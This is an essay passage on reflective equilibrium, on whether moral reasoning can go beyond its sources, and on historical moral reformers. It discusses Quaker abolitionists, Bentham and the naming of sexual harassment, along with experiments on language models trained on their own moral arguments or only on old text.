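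Rawls began only with "considered judgments", which people make when they are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain or lose from the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes a narrow version of the method, which only removes inconsistencies among these judgments, from the wide version that Rawls and Norman Daniels recommended. In the wide version, a person considers every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from fields such as psychology and economics. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this task.

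Reflective equilibrium does not behave like deductive closure, because people can give up the judgments they began with. The result may leave out some of those judgments. Adding an opinion can also remove a conclusion. For example, a woman who thinks it wrong to hurt animals for fun can approve of fishing until she accepts that the hook hurts the fish. The result may not be unique either. Rawls acknowledged that a person's starting judgments, or the course her reflection takes, might affect where she ends up.

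### How the order of revision changes the result

Suppose this woman now holds all three opinions: that hurting an animal for fun is wrong, that the hook hurts the fish, and that fishing for fun is fine. Any two of them are compatible, but all three together are not. She goes through them one at a time and keeps each one only if it is compatible with those she has already kept.

| Order in which she considers her opinions | What she drops | Where she ends up |
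|---|---|---|
| Principle, hook, fishing | Fishing for fun is fine | Fishing for fun is wrong |
| Fishing, principle, hook | The hook hurts the fish | Fishing is fine because it is painless |
| Fishing, hook, principle | Hurting an animal for fun is wrong | Hurting an animal for fun is sometimes fine |

All three results are consistent, and she reached them from the same opinions by the same method. She could use biology to rule out the second, but not to choose between the first and the third.

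People do not usually reflect this mechanically, and a careful person would ask which opinion she was least sure of. But care may not remove the effect of order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers. Neither reflection nor expertise in the subject reduced the effect.

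### A formal model of reflection

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a procedure that a computer can follow. A person's state consists of her commitments *C*, which are the statements she accepts, and a theory *T*, which is a set of principles. If her initial commitments were *C*₀, the state's score is

Z = α_A × account(*C*, *T*) + α_S × systematicity(*T*) + α_F × faithfulness(*C* | *C*₀),

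where the three weights add up to one. Account measures how closely the theory's consequences match her commitments. Systematicity is higher when few principles have many consequences, and faithfulness is higher when she has given up fewer of her initial commitments.

The procedure finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. It always stops, because the score never falls and there are finitely many states.

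One of their test cases has two possible end points. They stated it with abstract symbols, but a dispute about which hospital patients to treat first has the same structure. The two available principles are to treat whoever would benefit most and to treat people in order of arrival. The person starts with no principle, only the five judgments in the lower rows of the table.

| Statement | At the start | First end point | Second end point |
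|---|---|---|---|
| Treat whoever would benefit most | No view | Yes | No |
| Treat patients in order of arrival | No view | No | Yes |
| If two arrive together, treat the one who would benefit more | Yes | Yes | No view |
| Someone who would benefit far more can go ahead of someone who came earlier | Yes | Yes | No |
| A patient's wealth should make no difference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone who would benefit only slightly more should wait their turn | Yes | No | Yes |
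| If two would benefit equally, treat the one who came first | Yes | No view | Yes |

In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, two theories score equally well at the start, one based on order of arrival and the other on benefit. The procedure chooses between them at random, and that choice determines which end point it reaches. Here it adopts order of arrival, with the judgment about patients who arrive together as a second principle. It then rejects the judgment that someone who would benefit far more can go ahead, because the theory contradicts it. Next it drops the second principle to make the theory simpler, and finally it drops the judgment about patients who arrive together, which the theory no longer explains.

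Many people would think the starting judgments more sensible than either result. Those judgments fit a reasonable compromise, in which the choice depends on expected benefit unless the difference is small. The procedure can't find this compromise because it chooses principles from a fixed list that doesn't include it. The weights also favour simplicity, with 0.55 for systematicity and 0.1 for faithfulness. However, Beisbart and colleagues report that a range of nearby weights gives the same results.

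They also ran the procedure from 500 random sets of starting commitments. In 95% of these runs, it ended in a state with the highest score possible from that starting point. When they used their four test cases and varied the weights at random instead, the figure was 88%. So the procedure is good at finding the best available state for one person, but we can't tell from this whether different people would reach the same state.

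### Whether people converge

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, simulated ten people who each reflect alone. Each moral case in the simulation is a row of yes/no features, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a typical case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features that can differ from the typical case for the principle to still apply. With four features and a tolerance of 25%, the principle based on YYYN covers YYYN itself and the four cases that differ from it in one feature.

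Suppose two people hold this principle and both feel that it should also cover NYYY, which differs from their typical case in two features. One changes her typical case to NYYN and the other changes hers to YYYY. Each has made the smallest change that covers the new case, but they now disagree about six of the sixteen possible cases. In the simulation, a person can also change the tolerance, ignore her feeling about the case, or postpone the decision.

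Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the simulation so that every person reaches an equilibrium, but the ten people rarely all reached the same one, even with the same starting principle and strategy. They agreed more often when they also shared feelings about cases and those feelings followed a pattern, but agreement still wasn't guaranteed. The simulation may exaggerate the effect of early choices, because its people can never reconsider a case they have accepted or rejected. It also leaves out conversation, which Baumgaertner and Lassiter think probably explains much of the agreement in real communities.

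Freivogel's *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (2023) reports other simulations, in which reflection made views more alike but did not lead to a unique result.

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that a powerful AI should aim at humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. This goes beyond reflective closure, because "knew more" can include facts that no one has yet recorded. The AI would act on these extrapolated wishes where they agreed, so the proposal depends on them converging enough to guide action. In the 2013 forum discussion *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, one commenter added that even one person's views might never settle, and could keep changing as she returned to arguments she had already considered.

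### Two readings of the closure version

If reflection can end in several places, the closure version can be read in two ways. On the broad reading, the reflective closure contains everything that any possible reflection could reach, using any order of revision and any principle that anyone might think of. The closure version is then nearly true by definition, because anything a learner works out from its data without new input counts as a product of reflection. Without new input, the learner could get outside the closure only by luck.

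But a limit this broad excludes very little. The closure of the woman's three opinions about fishing contains both the view that fishing for fun is wrong and the view that it is fine, so we can't tell which a learner will reach just from knowing that it must stay inside the closure. Critics make a similar complaint about reflective equilibrium. Peter Singer called the wide version "close to vacuous", because its defenders can treat any rival way of doing ethics as one more argument to consider. T. M. Scanlon accepted most of this charge, but replied that people using the method still may not treat any class of judgments as justified in advance or leave out any class of considered judgments. Neither rule specifies how far reflection can go, so his reply does not make the limit in the closure version more definite.

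On the narrow reading, the closure contains only what a particular method reaches, whether that method is deduction, Beisbart and colleagues' procedure, or a year of careful thought by the sources themselves. The closure version is then a substantive claim, and for some methods it is false. The starting judgments in the hospital example logically exclude both principles, so a learner that adopts either one has left the deductive closure of those judgments. A learner that thinks of the compromise principle has gone beyond what Beisbart and colleagues' procedure can reach from its fixed list.

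Leaving a closure is not always an improvement. Someone who treats patients strictly in order of arrival has left the deductive closure of the starting judgments, but she may let a patient die because he arrived second.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, seems to offer a limit that applies to every method. Let T be the truth about some question, D a learner's data and Y its output. The mutual information I(T;D) is the average number of bits by which knowing D reduces uncertainty about T. The data-processing inequality is

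I(T;Y) ≤ I(T;D).

It holds whenever Y depends on T only through D. The learner can process its data in any way, and can even use random numbers, provided they are unrelated to the truth. D has to include everything that could carry information about T. For a chatbot, that means people's ratings and any web search results as well as the text it first learned from.

This is why no amount of thought can settle question 8 in the earlier example. Nothing in the data bears on it, so I(T;D) is zero and I(T;Y) must be zero too.

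The inequality does not support the claim that a learner is limited to average opinion or to its best single source. The three independent voters from Condorcet's arithmetic are each right 60% of the time. On a question where "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be right, one voter's answer carries about 0.03 bits of information about the truth, the majority verdict about 0.06, and the three answers together about 0.08. The verdict carries less than the three answers because it does not record whether the vote was unanimous. A learner that takes the majority answer therefore does better than any of its sources without having more information than its data contains.

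The inequality also does not rule out drawing new conclusions from old premises. In the fishing example with A, B and C, data that establish both premises already contain all the information needed to reach the conclusion, even though no source has drawn it. A learner that draws it adds no information in this sense, but gives people an answer they did not have.

Theorems are a more extreme case. A theorem could not have been false, so there is no uncertainty for the data to reduce, and both sides of the inequality are zero whether or not the learner finds a proof. Many philosophers think basic moral truths could not have been false either. If so, the inequality does not prevent a learner from discovering them by reasoning, though it gives no reason to expect that a learner will.

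### What computation adds

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that standard information theory misses the value of reasoning because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For such an observer, the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules, studied no human games and became superhuman by playing against itself. By the standard measures it learned almost nothing, since a short program could reproduce its training. But anyone with limited computing power would find the trained system far more useful than the rules.

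Finzi and colleagues therefore measure what an observer with limited time can learn. Among all programs *P* that run within the time limit, they choose the one that minimises

|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)],

where |*P*| is the program's length in bits and the second term is the average number of bits needed to describe the data *X* with its help. They call the length of the chosen program "epiplexity". It measures the structure that this observer can find in the data, while the second term measures what still looks random.

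To show that computation can create such structure, the researchers used rows of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They applied each rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. With one rule, the models soon predicted the result perfectly and had little to learn. With a second, the result looked random and the models made no progress. With a third, the models kept improving and learned a great deal of structure. All three rules are equally simple and take the same amount of computation, so computation can create structure worth learning, but not always.

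Finzi and colleagues also argue that predicting a text can require reasoning that its author never did. They are answering an argument close to the circularity objection. It holds that a model trained to predict human writing does best by matching the process that produced it, so it seems unable to learn anything that the process did not contain. Their example comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. To predict the murderer's name near the end of a detective novel, a model has to work out who did it from the clues. The author may never have done this, because she could choose the murderer first and add the clues afterwards.

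This shows that a learner may need abilities its sources never used, but not that it will have better moral judgment. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity does not guarantee success at any particular task. AlphaZero also had a decisive advantage over a moral reasoner, since the rules of chess determined the result of every game, while no comparable rules determine whether reflection on moral opinion has succeeded.

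### When reflection makes opinion worse

Suppose a man in a slave society believes that all people have an equal right to freedom, that enslaved people are people, and that slavery is permissible. He can make his views consistent by rejecting slavery, but he can also do so by rejecting equal rights, which may be the smaller change if he has defended slavery all his life. If he does, he loses a belief that might have led him to help someone escape. George Fitzhugh, a Virginian who defended slavery in the 1850s, similarly denied that all men are created equal, and he argued that slavery suited white workers as well as black ones.

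Several features of reflective equilibrium could help prevent this result. Rawls excluded judgments by people who stand to gain from the answer. This would disqualify a slaveholder's opinion of slavery, but not the same opinion held by a neighbour who owned no slaves and had learned it at school. Daniels required background theories to have some support apart from the moral judgments they are meant to justify. A belief in natural inferiority held only to defend slavery would fail this test, but one held because respected scientists of the day taught it might pass.

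Rawls also allowed people to discard judgments they feel unsure about, and this could do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes someone with far-right commitments who still feels some attraction to equality and liberty but has little confidence in either. Discarding those judgments would remove what he might have used to correct his views. A learner that sharpens its sources' opinions does something similar when it drops a minority view.

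Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath raise the same difficulty with an extreme case, a person who sincerely judges that killing at random is morally required. Her judgment would qualify as a starting point under the standard account, and she could build a coherent view around it. Defenders compare her to a scientist whose unshakeable belief in creationism spoils otherwise careful work, and say that neither case discredits the method. Scanlon adds that someone can search for equilibrium conscientiously and still not be justified in accepting the result.

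According to these replies, reflection is a way to justify beliefs, but it can also lead to bad ones. If consistency were the only measure of moral progress, the defender of slavery would have improved by becoming more consistent.

### Training a model on its own moral arguments

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, tested whether practice in moral argument improves a language model's judgment when the model is its own judge. The Google DeepMind researchers used a small version of Gemma 4, an open model, and 156 dilemmas from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Crime and Punishment*. They used a logic program to check that each dilemma involved two incompatible duties.

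For each dilemma, the model argued from five assigned ethical positions, such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. It wrote eight answers for each position, then compared every pair of answers twice, reversing their order the second time. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Training then made the model more likely to write the kind of argument it had preferred.

The untrained model judged arguments reasonably well. On a separate set of arguments that people had rated, it agreed with strong human preferences 93% of the time, among pairs where its choice did not depend on the order of the arguments. But this ability to judge arguments did not lead to better moral judgment.

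| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on an ambiguous dilemma changes when the options are reversed | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with whoever is telling the story, whichever side that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Model picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

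The model became more decisive, and its verdicts depended less on the order of the options. It used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. But it still tended to agree with whoever was telling the story, it accepted users' assumptions more readily, and it became slightly worse at interpreting fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict uses the premise the user has supplied because it is the easiest one available, but they have not tested this explanation.

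Even the gain in consistency was limited to giving verdicts. When the trained model judged other people's arguments, its preference changed with the order in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training. The gain also didn't require training. With four well-chosen examples in its prompt, the untrained model changed its verdicts with the order only 2.1% of the time. It also sided with the storyteller less often, in 26.8% of cases, but accepted the user's framing in 29% of posts.

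Some of these measurements are uncertain. The model itself scored the tests of whether it gave indirect advice and whether it accepted the user's framing. A larger model that rescored the answers found the same direction of change, but judged that the untrained model had accepted the user's framing in 54.3% of its replies, compared with 5.2% in the original scoring. The fable test recognises only one correct moral for each story. The researchers trained only one size of model, once in each configuration. They never used a fixed outside judge, so they can't tell whether the problem arose because the model judged its own arguments.

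The experiment also left out much of what Rawls meant by reflection. The model defended positions the researchers assigned, so its training rewarded advocacy and did little to reward revising its own views. Giving the same verdict when the options are swapped is also a weak form of consistency, because a model could do this while holding contradictory principles. A closer test of reflective equilibrium would reward a model for finding and resolving conflicts among its own judgments, then check the results against a standard other than consistency.

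## Moral reformers: what they started from and what they added

A moral reformer defends a moral view that nearly everyone around her rejects but most people later accept. Reformers learn their morality from the same parents, laws and sermons as everyone else, so we can use them to test how far a learner can get beyond its sources. The closure version could be true of people if the opinions around reformers already contained everything they needed, but it is false if they needed evidence that nobody had recorded.

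### Quakers against slavery

On 18 April 1688, four Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, signed a protest against slavery and sent it to their monthly meeting. In *Germantown Protest, 1688*, Mueller calls it the first organised protest against slavery in the Americas, although enslaved people had been organising revolts there since the 1520s.

Slavery was legal in England's American colonies, and many Quakers owned slaves, including William Penn, who founded Pennsylvania. But Quaker opinion had begun to vary. The movement's founder, George Fox, had urged slaveholders in Barbados to treat enslaved people well and to consider freeing them after a term of years. In 1676 the preacher William Edmundson went further and condemned slaveholding itself.

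*Germantown Friends' Protest Against Slavery, 1688* argued from rules its readers already professed. Quakers accepted the Golden Rule, and the four signers said it applied whatever a person's "generation, descent or Colour". Quakers condemned theft, so they should not buy people whom others had stolen. They condemned adultery, yet slaveholders took wives from their husbands and gave them to other men. Pennsylvania granted liberty of conscience, so it should grant liberty of the body too. Quakers also refused to bear arms, and the signers asked whether masters would take up the sword if their slaves fought for their freedom.

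The new step was to apply these rules to Africans. The signers' main factual claim was that most enslaved people had come against their will, and they had heard this from others. Even their conclusion was less new to them than to their neighbours. They came from Dutch- and German-speaking communities, and they wrote that reports of slavery in Pennsylvania horrified their friends in Europe.

None of the meetings answered the argument. The monthly meeting thought the matter too "weighty" to handle, the quarterly meeting agreed, and the Yearly Meeting declined to give a judgment. In 1696 another Quaker, Cadwalader Morgan, considered buying a slave to have more time for religious meetings. At first he worried about practical problems, such as the slave running away. After waiting for divine guidance, he concluded that he had no freedom to buy anyone. That year the Yearly Meeting advised members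 not to encourage the import of more Africans, but it did not forbid the trade. According to Mueller, the Quakers officially denounced slavery 88 years after the Germantown protest.

Benjamin Lay and John Woolman did much to bring this about. Lay kept a shop in Barbados around 1720 and saw how planters starved and beat the people they owned. After he moved to Pennsylvania, he staged protests to shock slaveholders. At the Yearly Meeting of 1738 he drove a sword through a hollowed-out book that hid a bladder of blood-red juice, splashing the Quakers near him. The Quakers disowned him. Woolman was a shop assistant in New Jersey when his employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. He wrote it, regretted it, and later refused similar requests. He spent years visiting slaveholding Quakers to reason with them in private, and when he stayed in their homes, he paid the enslaved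 people who served him. In 1758 the Yearly Meeting agreed to bar members who bought or sold slaves from taking part in its business.

### Bentham's unpublished essay

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham wrote *Offences Against One's Self* in about 1785, when English law punished sex between men with hanging. Louis Crompton, who edited the essay, describes it as the first known argument for homosexual law reform in England. It was first published in 1978.

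Almost everyone who wrote about sex between men in print condemned it, but they gave different reasons, and Bentham tested each reason in turn. William Blackstone, the leading authority on English law, classed it as an offence against security. Bentham replied that nobody has anything to fear when both partners are willing. Montesquieu thought it weakened men. Bentham knew of no physiological argument for this and pointed out that sex between men was common among the soldiers of ancient Greece and Rome, who were reputed to be stronger and braver than modern Europeans.

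Voltaire suggested that sodomy would destroy the human race if it became general. Bentham answered that men need less than a hundredth of their sexual activity to keep up the population. He added that if concern for population justified burning men alive for sodomy, then monks, being celibate, "ought to be roasted alive by a slow fire". He also cited David Hume and Adam Smith for the view that the food supply, not sexual desire, determines the size of the population.

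Under the principle of utility, Bentham judged acts by the pleasure and pain they produce. Sex between willing men gave both of them pleasure and caused nobody pain, so he could find no reason to punish it, though he had been tormenting himself "for years" to find one. He still called such acts "abominations". He may have meant it or been protecting himself, since Crompton reports that Bentham's notes show how anxious he was about expressing his views.

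Bentham added the conclusion and the refusal to treat disgust as a reason for punishment. He took his evidence from ancient literature and other people's arguments, and he had poor evidence about the lives of men who had to hide what they did. Bentham believed that people in Amsterdam heard of sex between men only two or three times a century, although Dutch courts had executed dozens of men for it in 1730 and 1731.

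### Naming sexual harassment

In the early 1970s, most Americans regarded a boss's sexual advances as a private matter. *How Did Diverse Activists in the Second Wave of the Women's Movement* (Baker, 2005) describes six lawsuits by women whose employers had tolerated such behaviour. Federal district courts ruled on the cases between 1974 and 1976, and all but one decided that the behaviour was not sex discrimination. Employers called the complaints trivial, a matter of "bad manners".

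Carmita Wood was an administrative assistant at Cornell University. She resigned after the stress of fending off a professor's advances made her ill, and New York State refused her unemployment benefits because her reasons were "personal". She sought help from Lin Farley, who taught a course on women and work at Cornell. Farley's students had been telling one another about their work, and each had left or lost at least one job because of how men behaved. Farley's colleague Karen Sauvigné recalled that none of them had told anyone before.

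The women decided to campaign and needed a name for the problem. The journalist Erin Blakemore reports that they considered "coercion" and "intimidation" before choosing "sexual harassment". One of the earliest printed uses of the phrase is in a press release by Farley, Meyer and Sauvigné (1975), *Working Women Join to Fight Sexual Exploitation*. A month later, 275 women came to a public meeting in Ithaca, and about twenty described what had happened to them.

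The campaigners also argued from standards that people already accepted. In the press release, Wood compared leering and pinching to poor lighting and safety hazards, which nobody expected workers to tolerate. Three of the six women who sued were African American, and Baker explains that they drew on court rulings about racial harassment. Two of them worked for federal agencies that dealt with race discrimination. In July 1977 a federal appeals court accepted that sexual harassment violated the Civil Rights Act of 1964. The campaigners had added a shared name for the problem and the knowledge that it was widespread.

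### Applying values that people already professed

The philosopher Michael Walzer argues that effective social critics interpret the values of their own society and show that its practices violate them. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams similarly holds that moral progress comes from understanding and living up to moral ideas that people already have. She blames much wrongdoing on "affected ignorance", a refusal to find out what one could and should know.

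The Germantown protest fits this account almost perfectly. Anyone who accepted that buying stolen goods is wrong, and that traders had stolen many of the enslaved people, could have concluded that buying them was wrong. The 88-year delay doesn't count against the account, even though the argument has so few steps, because the closure version concerns what people could conclude on reflection, not how quickly they accept it. Many leading Quakers also owned slaves, which gave them a motive not to dwell on the argument.

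Bentham fits Walzer's idea of a critic less well, because he was replacing a shared standard more than interpreting one. Most of his contemporaries did not claim to judge acts by pleasure and pain alone, and they would have counted their disgust as a reason. But other philosophers had already published versions of the principle of utility, and educated men knew the ancient authors he cited. A contemporary could have reached his conclusion from existing books, so Bentham's essay supports the closure version.

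Wood's comparison with poor lighting and the plaintiffs' use of race-discrimination law also fit Walzer's account, but neither explains how the women learned that their experience was common.

### What experience added

Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, doubts that argument alone can correct people who benefit from a wrong. In her work on abolition, she argues that power biases moral reasoning, so slaveholders could always find replies to good arguments. She gives much of the credit for abolition to resistance by enslaved people and their allies, and to what people learned by trying emancipation. Defenders of slavery predicted, for example, that freed people would not work unless forced to. People could settle whether this was true by freeing those who were enslaved, but not by reflecting on existing opinions.

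Experience clearly mattered to Lay and Woolman, but it may not have given them evidence. An experience can reveal a fact that nobody has recorded, or it can make someone pay attention to a fact that everybody knows. The Yearly Meeting learned no new facts from Lay's bladder of red juice, since Pennsylvanians already knew that slavery was violent. If Lay's time in Barbados only made him care more about familiar facts, he may have stayed within the reflective closure of his sources. Experience was also not enough by itself, since planters saw far more of slavery than Woolman did and most of them defended it.

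The campaign against sexual harassment is stronger evidence for Anderson's account. Before Farley's class met, each woman knew what had happened to her but not that it had happened to the others. Because the women had kept silent, the information was not in newspapers, court reports or anything else a learner could have read. It was morally important because judges had dismissed the early cases as personal and isolated, which is harder to do when everyone in the class has had the same problem. Meyer and Sauvigné later commissioned a survey in which, according to Blakemore, more than 75% of respondents reported harassment, though women who answer a campaign's survey may not be typical.

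A learner that had only the opinions recorded in 1973 could not have worked out how common harassment was. Reasoning can reach the women's conclusion once their testimony is added to the data, but the conclusion is then within the closure of a larger body of data than the 1973 opinions.

### Making new concepts

The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses Wood as a central example in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She argues that women had no concept to make sense of what was happening to them, and that this gap was itself an injustice. Richard Rorty claimed more generally in his lecture "Feminism and Pragmatism" that people may be unable to see a practice as unjust, even when they suffer from it, until someone creates a new language for describing it.

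The lawsuits count against the strongest form of this claim. A court ruled on Paulette Barnes's case in August 1974, months before the Cornell group chose the phrase "sexual harassment", so Barnes had recognised and challenged the behaviour without it. Women had also described such behaviour long before, as Harriet Jacobs, who escaped from slavery, did in 1861 when she wrote about her owner's sexual pursuit of her. Critics of Fricker such as Rebecca Mason point out that people may fully understand a wrong they suffer while the wider public has no word for it. Farley said that the women needed to be "talking about the same thing", and the new phrase did make it easier for strangers to compare experiences and for researchers to count them.

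A new concept probably cannot take a learner outside the reflective closure of its data either. Defining a new word entirely in a theory's existing words adds no new conclusions in the old vocabulary, because anyone can replace the word with its definition. Sexual harassment is, roughly, unwanted sexual behaviour that makes someone's working conditions worse. Every word of that definition was available in 1970, so reflection could in principle have produced the concept.

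Finding the concept would have been harder. In the earlier example, three yes/no facts about an act allowed 256 possible moral rules. By the same count, five facts about an incident at work, such as whether it was sexual, whether it was welcome and whether the other person was a boss, allow 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible concepts. Logic alone does not determine which of them is worth having. The women at Cornell chose theirs because it matched what had happened to them, so in this case the new concept depended on new evidence.

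Rorty would probably reject the point about definitions, because he thought some new vocabularies cannot be translated into old ones. If that is true of any reform, the reform went beyond the closure of earlier opinion even if it required no new experience. The concept of sexual harassment does not look like an example, since judges explained it in terms of a law passed in 1964.

### What the reformers show about each version

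All three cases show that the average version is false for people. For instance, Bentham's opinion on whether the law should hang men for having sex with each other was far better than the average opinion he had read or heard.

Moral reformers are less decisive evidence against the best-opinion version, because it is difficult to show that no source already held a reformer's view. Enslaved people did not need Quakers to tell them that their enslavement was wrong, and the theologian Gregory of Nyssa had condemned slaveholding in the fourth century. Bentham had read about Greeks who saw nothing shameful in sex between men, and the English writer Thomas Cannon had published a defence of it in 1749, which the authorities suppressed.

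But we don't need to identify the first person to hold a view. If people now have a right answer that nobody once had, somebody was the first to have it, and that person cannot have taken it from a source. The best-opinion version can be true only if someone has always held every right moral answer that people hold now. This is hard to believe about the duties of employers, because nobody could have had opinions about them before there were employers.

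The closure version could be true of Bentham and the Germantown signers, who worked from published arguments and familiar rules, but it is false of the women at Cornell, who discovered something missing from the recorded opinions. This one case refutes it as a claim about all learners. Whether a language model can have anything comparable to the women's experience is a separate question.

### Hindsight and reformers who were wrong

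A sceptic could object that we call these people reformers only because we agree with them. If the defenders of slavery had won, their descendants might now admire a different set of pioneers. The philosopher Federico Bina separates moral change, which historians can describe without taking sides, from moral progress, which requires a standard with its own justification. His standard is agency, people's ability to decide and act for themselves. He adds that we can compare two imperfect societies without knowing what a perfect one looks like. He borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that knowing the *Mona Lisa* is the best painting in the world doesn't help someone choose between a Picasso and a Dalí.

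All three reforms increased agency overall, but the sceptic can reply that agency is a modern standard too. Judging the old views by the standards of their own time is more convincing. The Germantown signers' readers condemned theft and adultery, and the meetings never explained why slavery was an exception. Montesquieu's and Voltaire's claims about weakness and population were empirical, and Bentham's evidence against them did not depend on modern values. But this shows only that something was wrong with the established view, since a slaveholder could also remove an inconsistency by giving up equality, as the earlier example of George Fitzhugh illustrates.

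Many would-be reformers were wrong. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 and hoped that people would adopt the idea like a new religion. For several decades many did, and American states sterilised tens of thousands of people. In the 1970s some campaigners in Britain and France defended sex between adults and children. Their argument resembled Bentham's, since they claimed, falsely, that the children were willing and came to no harm. Adults who had been abused as children testified to the harm it had done. The same reformer can also be right about one thing and wrong about another. The principle of utility that led Bentham to oppose hanging also led him to propose confining poor people in privately run workhouses.

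Suppose 1,000 people each defend a moral view that nearly everyone rejects, and 20 of them are right. Those 20 refute the claim that nobody can exceed average opinion. But a learner that adopted every one of these unpopular views would be wrong about 98% of them. Some of the 20 may also have been lucky, and a lucky guess would not show that people can improve on what they learned. The reasons a reformer gives are the best evidence against luck, because even people who reject the conclusion of a good argument can check it.

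### Models of earlier centuries

Researchers could run a similar test on a machine by giving it only the opinions of an earlier time and checking whether it anticipates later reforms. *ProgressGym* comes fairly close to this. It took Llama 3, a modern open model, and trained it further on texts from each century from the 13th to the 21st, producing a small model and a large one for each century.

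They then compiled 5,104 questions about morality and people's views of the world. One asks whether being a team player matters more than expressing oneself. Another asks whether a student who has missed an assignment should accept the consequences or tell the professor that there was a family tragedy. In a sample exchange about the relation between God and the King, the 13th-century model's answer was that God is the ultimate ruler and the king is accountable to him. The 21st-century model's answer was that it depends on the culture and religion. But the 13th-century model's answer also included the statement that "in many monarchies" people think God appointed the king, which sounds more like a modern textbook than a person living under a medieval king.

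The worldviews in the models' answers mostly differed more the further apart their centuries were. Their answers about moral foundations, such as care and fairness, were similar in every century. The researchers suggest that basic morality has been fairly stable, but the similar answers may instead have come from Llama 3, which all the models share. The researchers accept that the models can reflect historical values only to a limited extent. They used a modern model to clean up the texts and translate old English into modern English, which may have introduced modern ideas.

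One of *ProgressGym*'s tests gives a learner the preferences of one century after another and scores it on how closely its values match those of later centuries' models. Some learners trained on the latest preferences, while others projected the trend of earlier centuries forward.

| Training method | Learners that followed the latest preferences | Learners that extended the trend |
|---|---|---|
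| Ratings, with a second model that learns to predict them | 16.8 to 23.3 | 5.1 to 29.5 |
| Ratings alone | 31.3 to 31.7 | 29.8 to 31.3 |

Extending the trend helped in some versions and hurt in others, and the researchers call these results exploratory. Even a high score would not show that a learner had predicted a reform, because the models it trained on all came from Llama 3, whose training data already covered abolition and sexual harassment.

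Trends are also a poor guide to which reforms are right. In 1913, someone extending the trend of the previous thirty years would have predicted growing support for eugenics. And trends exist only for questions people are already asking. *ProgressGym* recognises this as a basic difficulty, since entirely new concepts seem to have driven much of past moral progress.

### Models trained only on old text

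Further training does not seem to remove what a model has learned from modern text. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that a modern model trained further on period prose could fool an automated judge, but human readers could still tell its writing from authentic historical text. They tentatively concluded that a model may have to be trained on period prose from the start. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* compares a modern model to a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 who cannot forget the war that followed.

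Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. A team of economic historians built Ranke-4B, a family of models trained on 80 billion tokens, with cut-off dates from 1913 to 1946. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, which was trained on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. The models in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) were trained on Polish text written before 1918, but they can only continue a text, so researchers can't simply ask them for a moral opinion.

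The main tests of these models so far have measured whether they contain information they should not. Luo and colleagues asked several of them to explain and date historical events. In the table, the lower figure in each range includes only answers that also give the right year.

| Model | Cut-off | Events before the cut-off that it could explain | Later events that it could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
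| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 34.5% to 53.3% | 0.0% to 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% to 20.3% | 0.1% to 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% to 13.5% | 0.0% to 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% to 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last column is weaker evidence against a leak than it looks, because TypewriterLM failed to explain about 80% of the events before its cut-off. It could have read about many later events without being able to explain them. One later event it did explain was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the law behind the first sexual harassment cases. Luo and colleagues traced the leak to a journal or series that began before 1913 but continued long afterwards, and their date filter had let the later volumes through. Another team's model, Talkie-1930, correctly identified the American president of 1936.

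Modern values are harder to detect in a model than knowledge of modern events. Luo and colleagues say that attitudes from after 1913 may also have leaked into TypewriterLM, and that researchers would have to elicit particular answers and judge them to find out. Modern attitudes can also enter when developers teach a model to answer questions, because they often use another chatbot's answers as examples. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues took the answers from old documents and allowed only words found in the source passage, plus a short list of words such as "the", although a modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the first thousand questions.

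A model can also fail a moral test because it is weak. TypewriterLM correctly answered 43% of a set of easy school science questions, while a smaller modern model answered 77%. Poor scans of old books are part of the problem. According to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, Talkie's developers found that training on standard machine transcriptions gave only 30% of the performance that human transcriptions gave with the same computing power.

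A fair test may be impossible for the Germantown protest. *ProgressGym*'s collection of early English books contains about 7 billion characters, or very roughly 1.6 billion tokens. That is about 3% of TypewriterLM's training data, and TypewriterLM is already a weak model.

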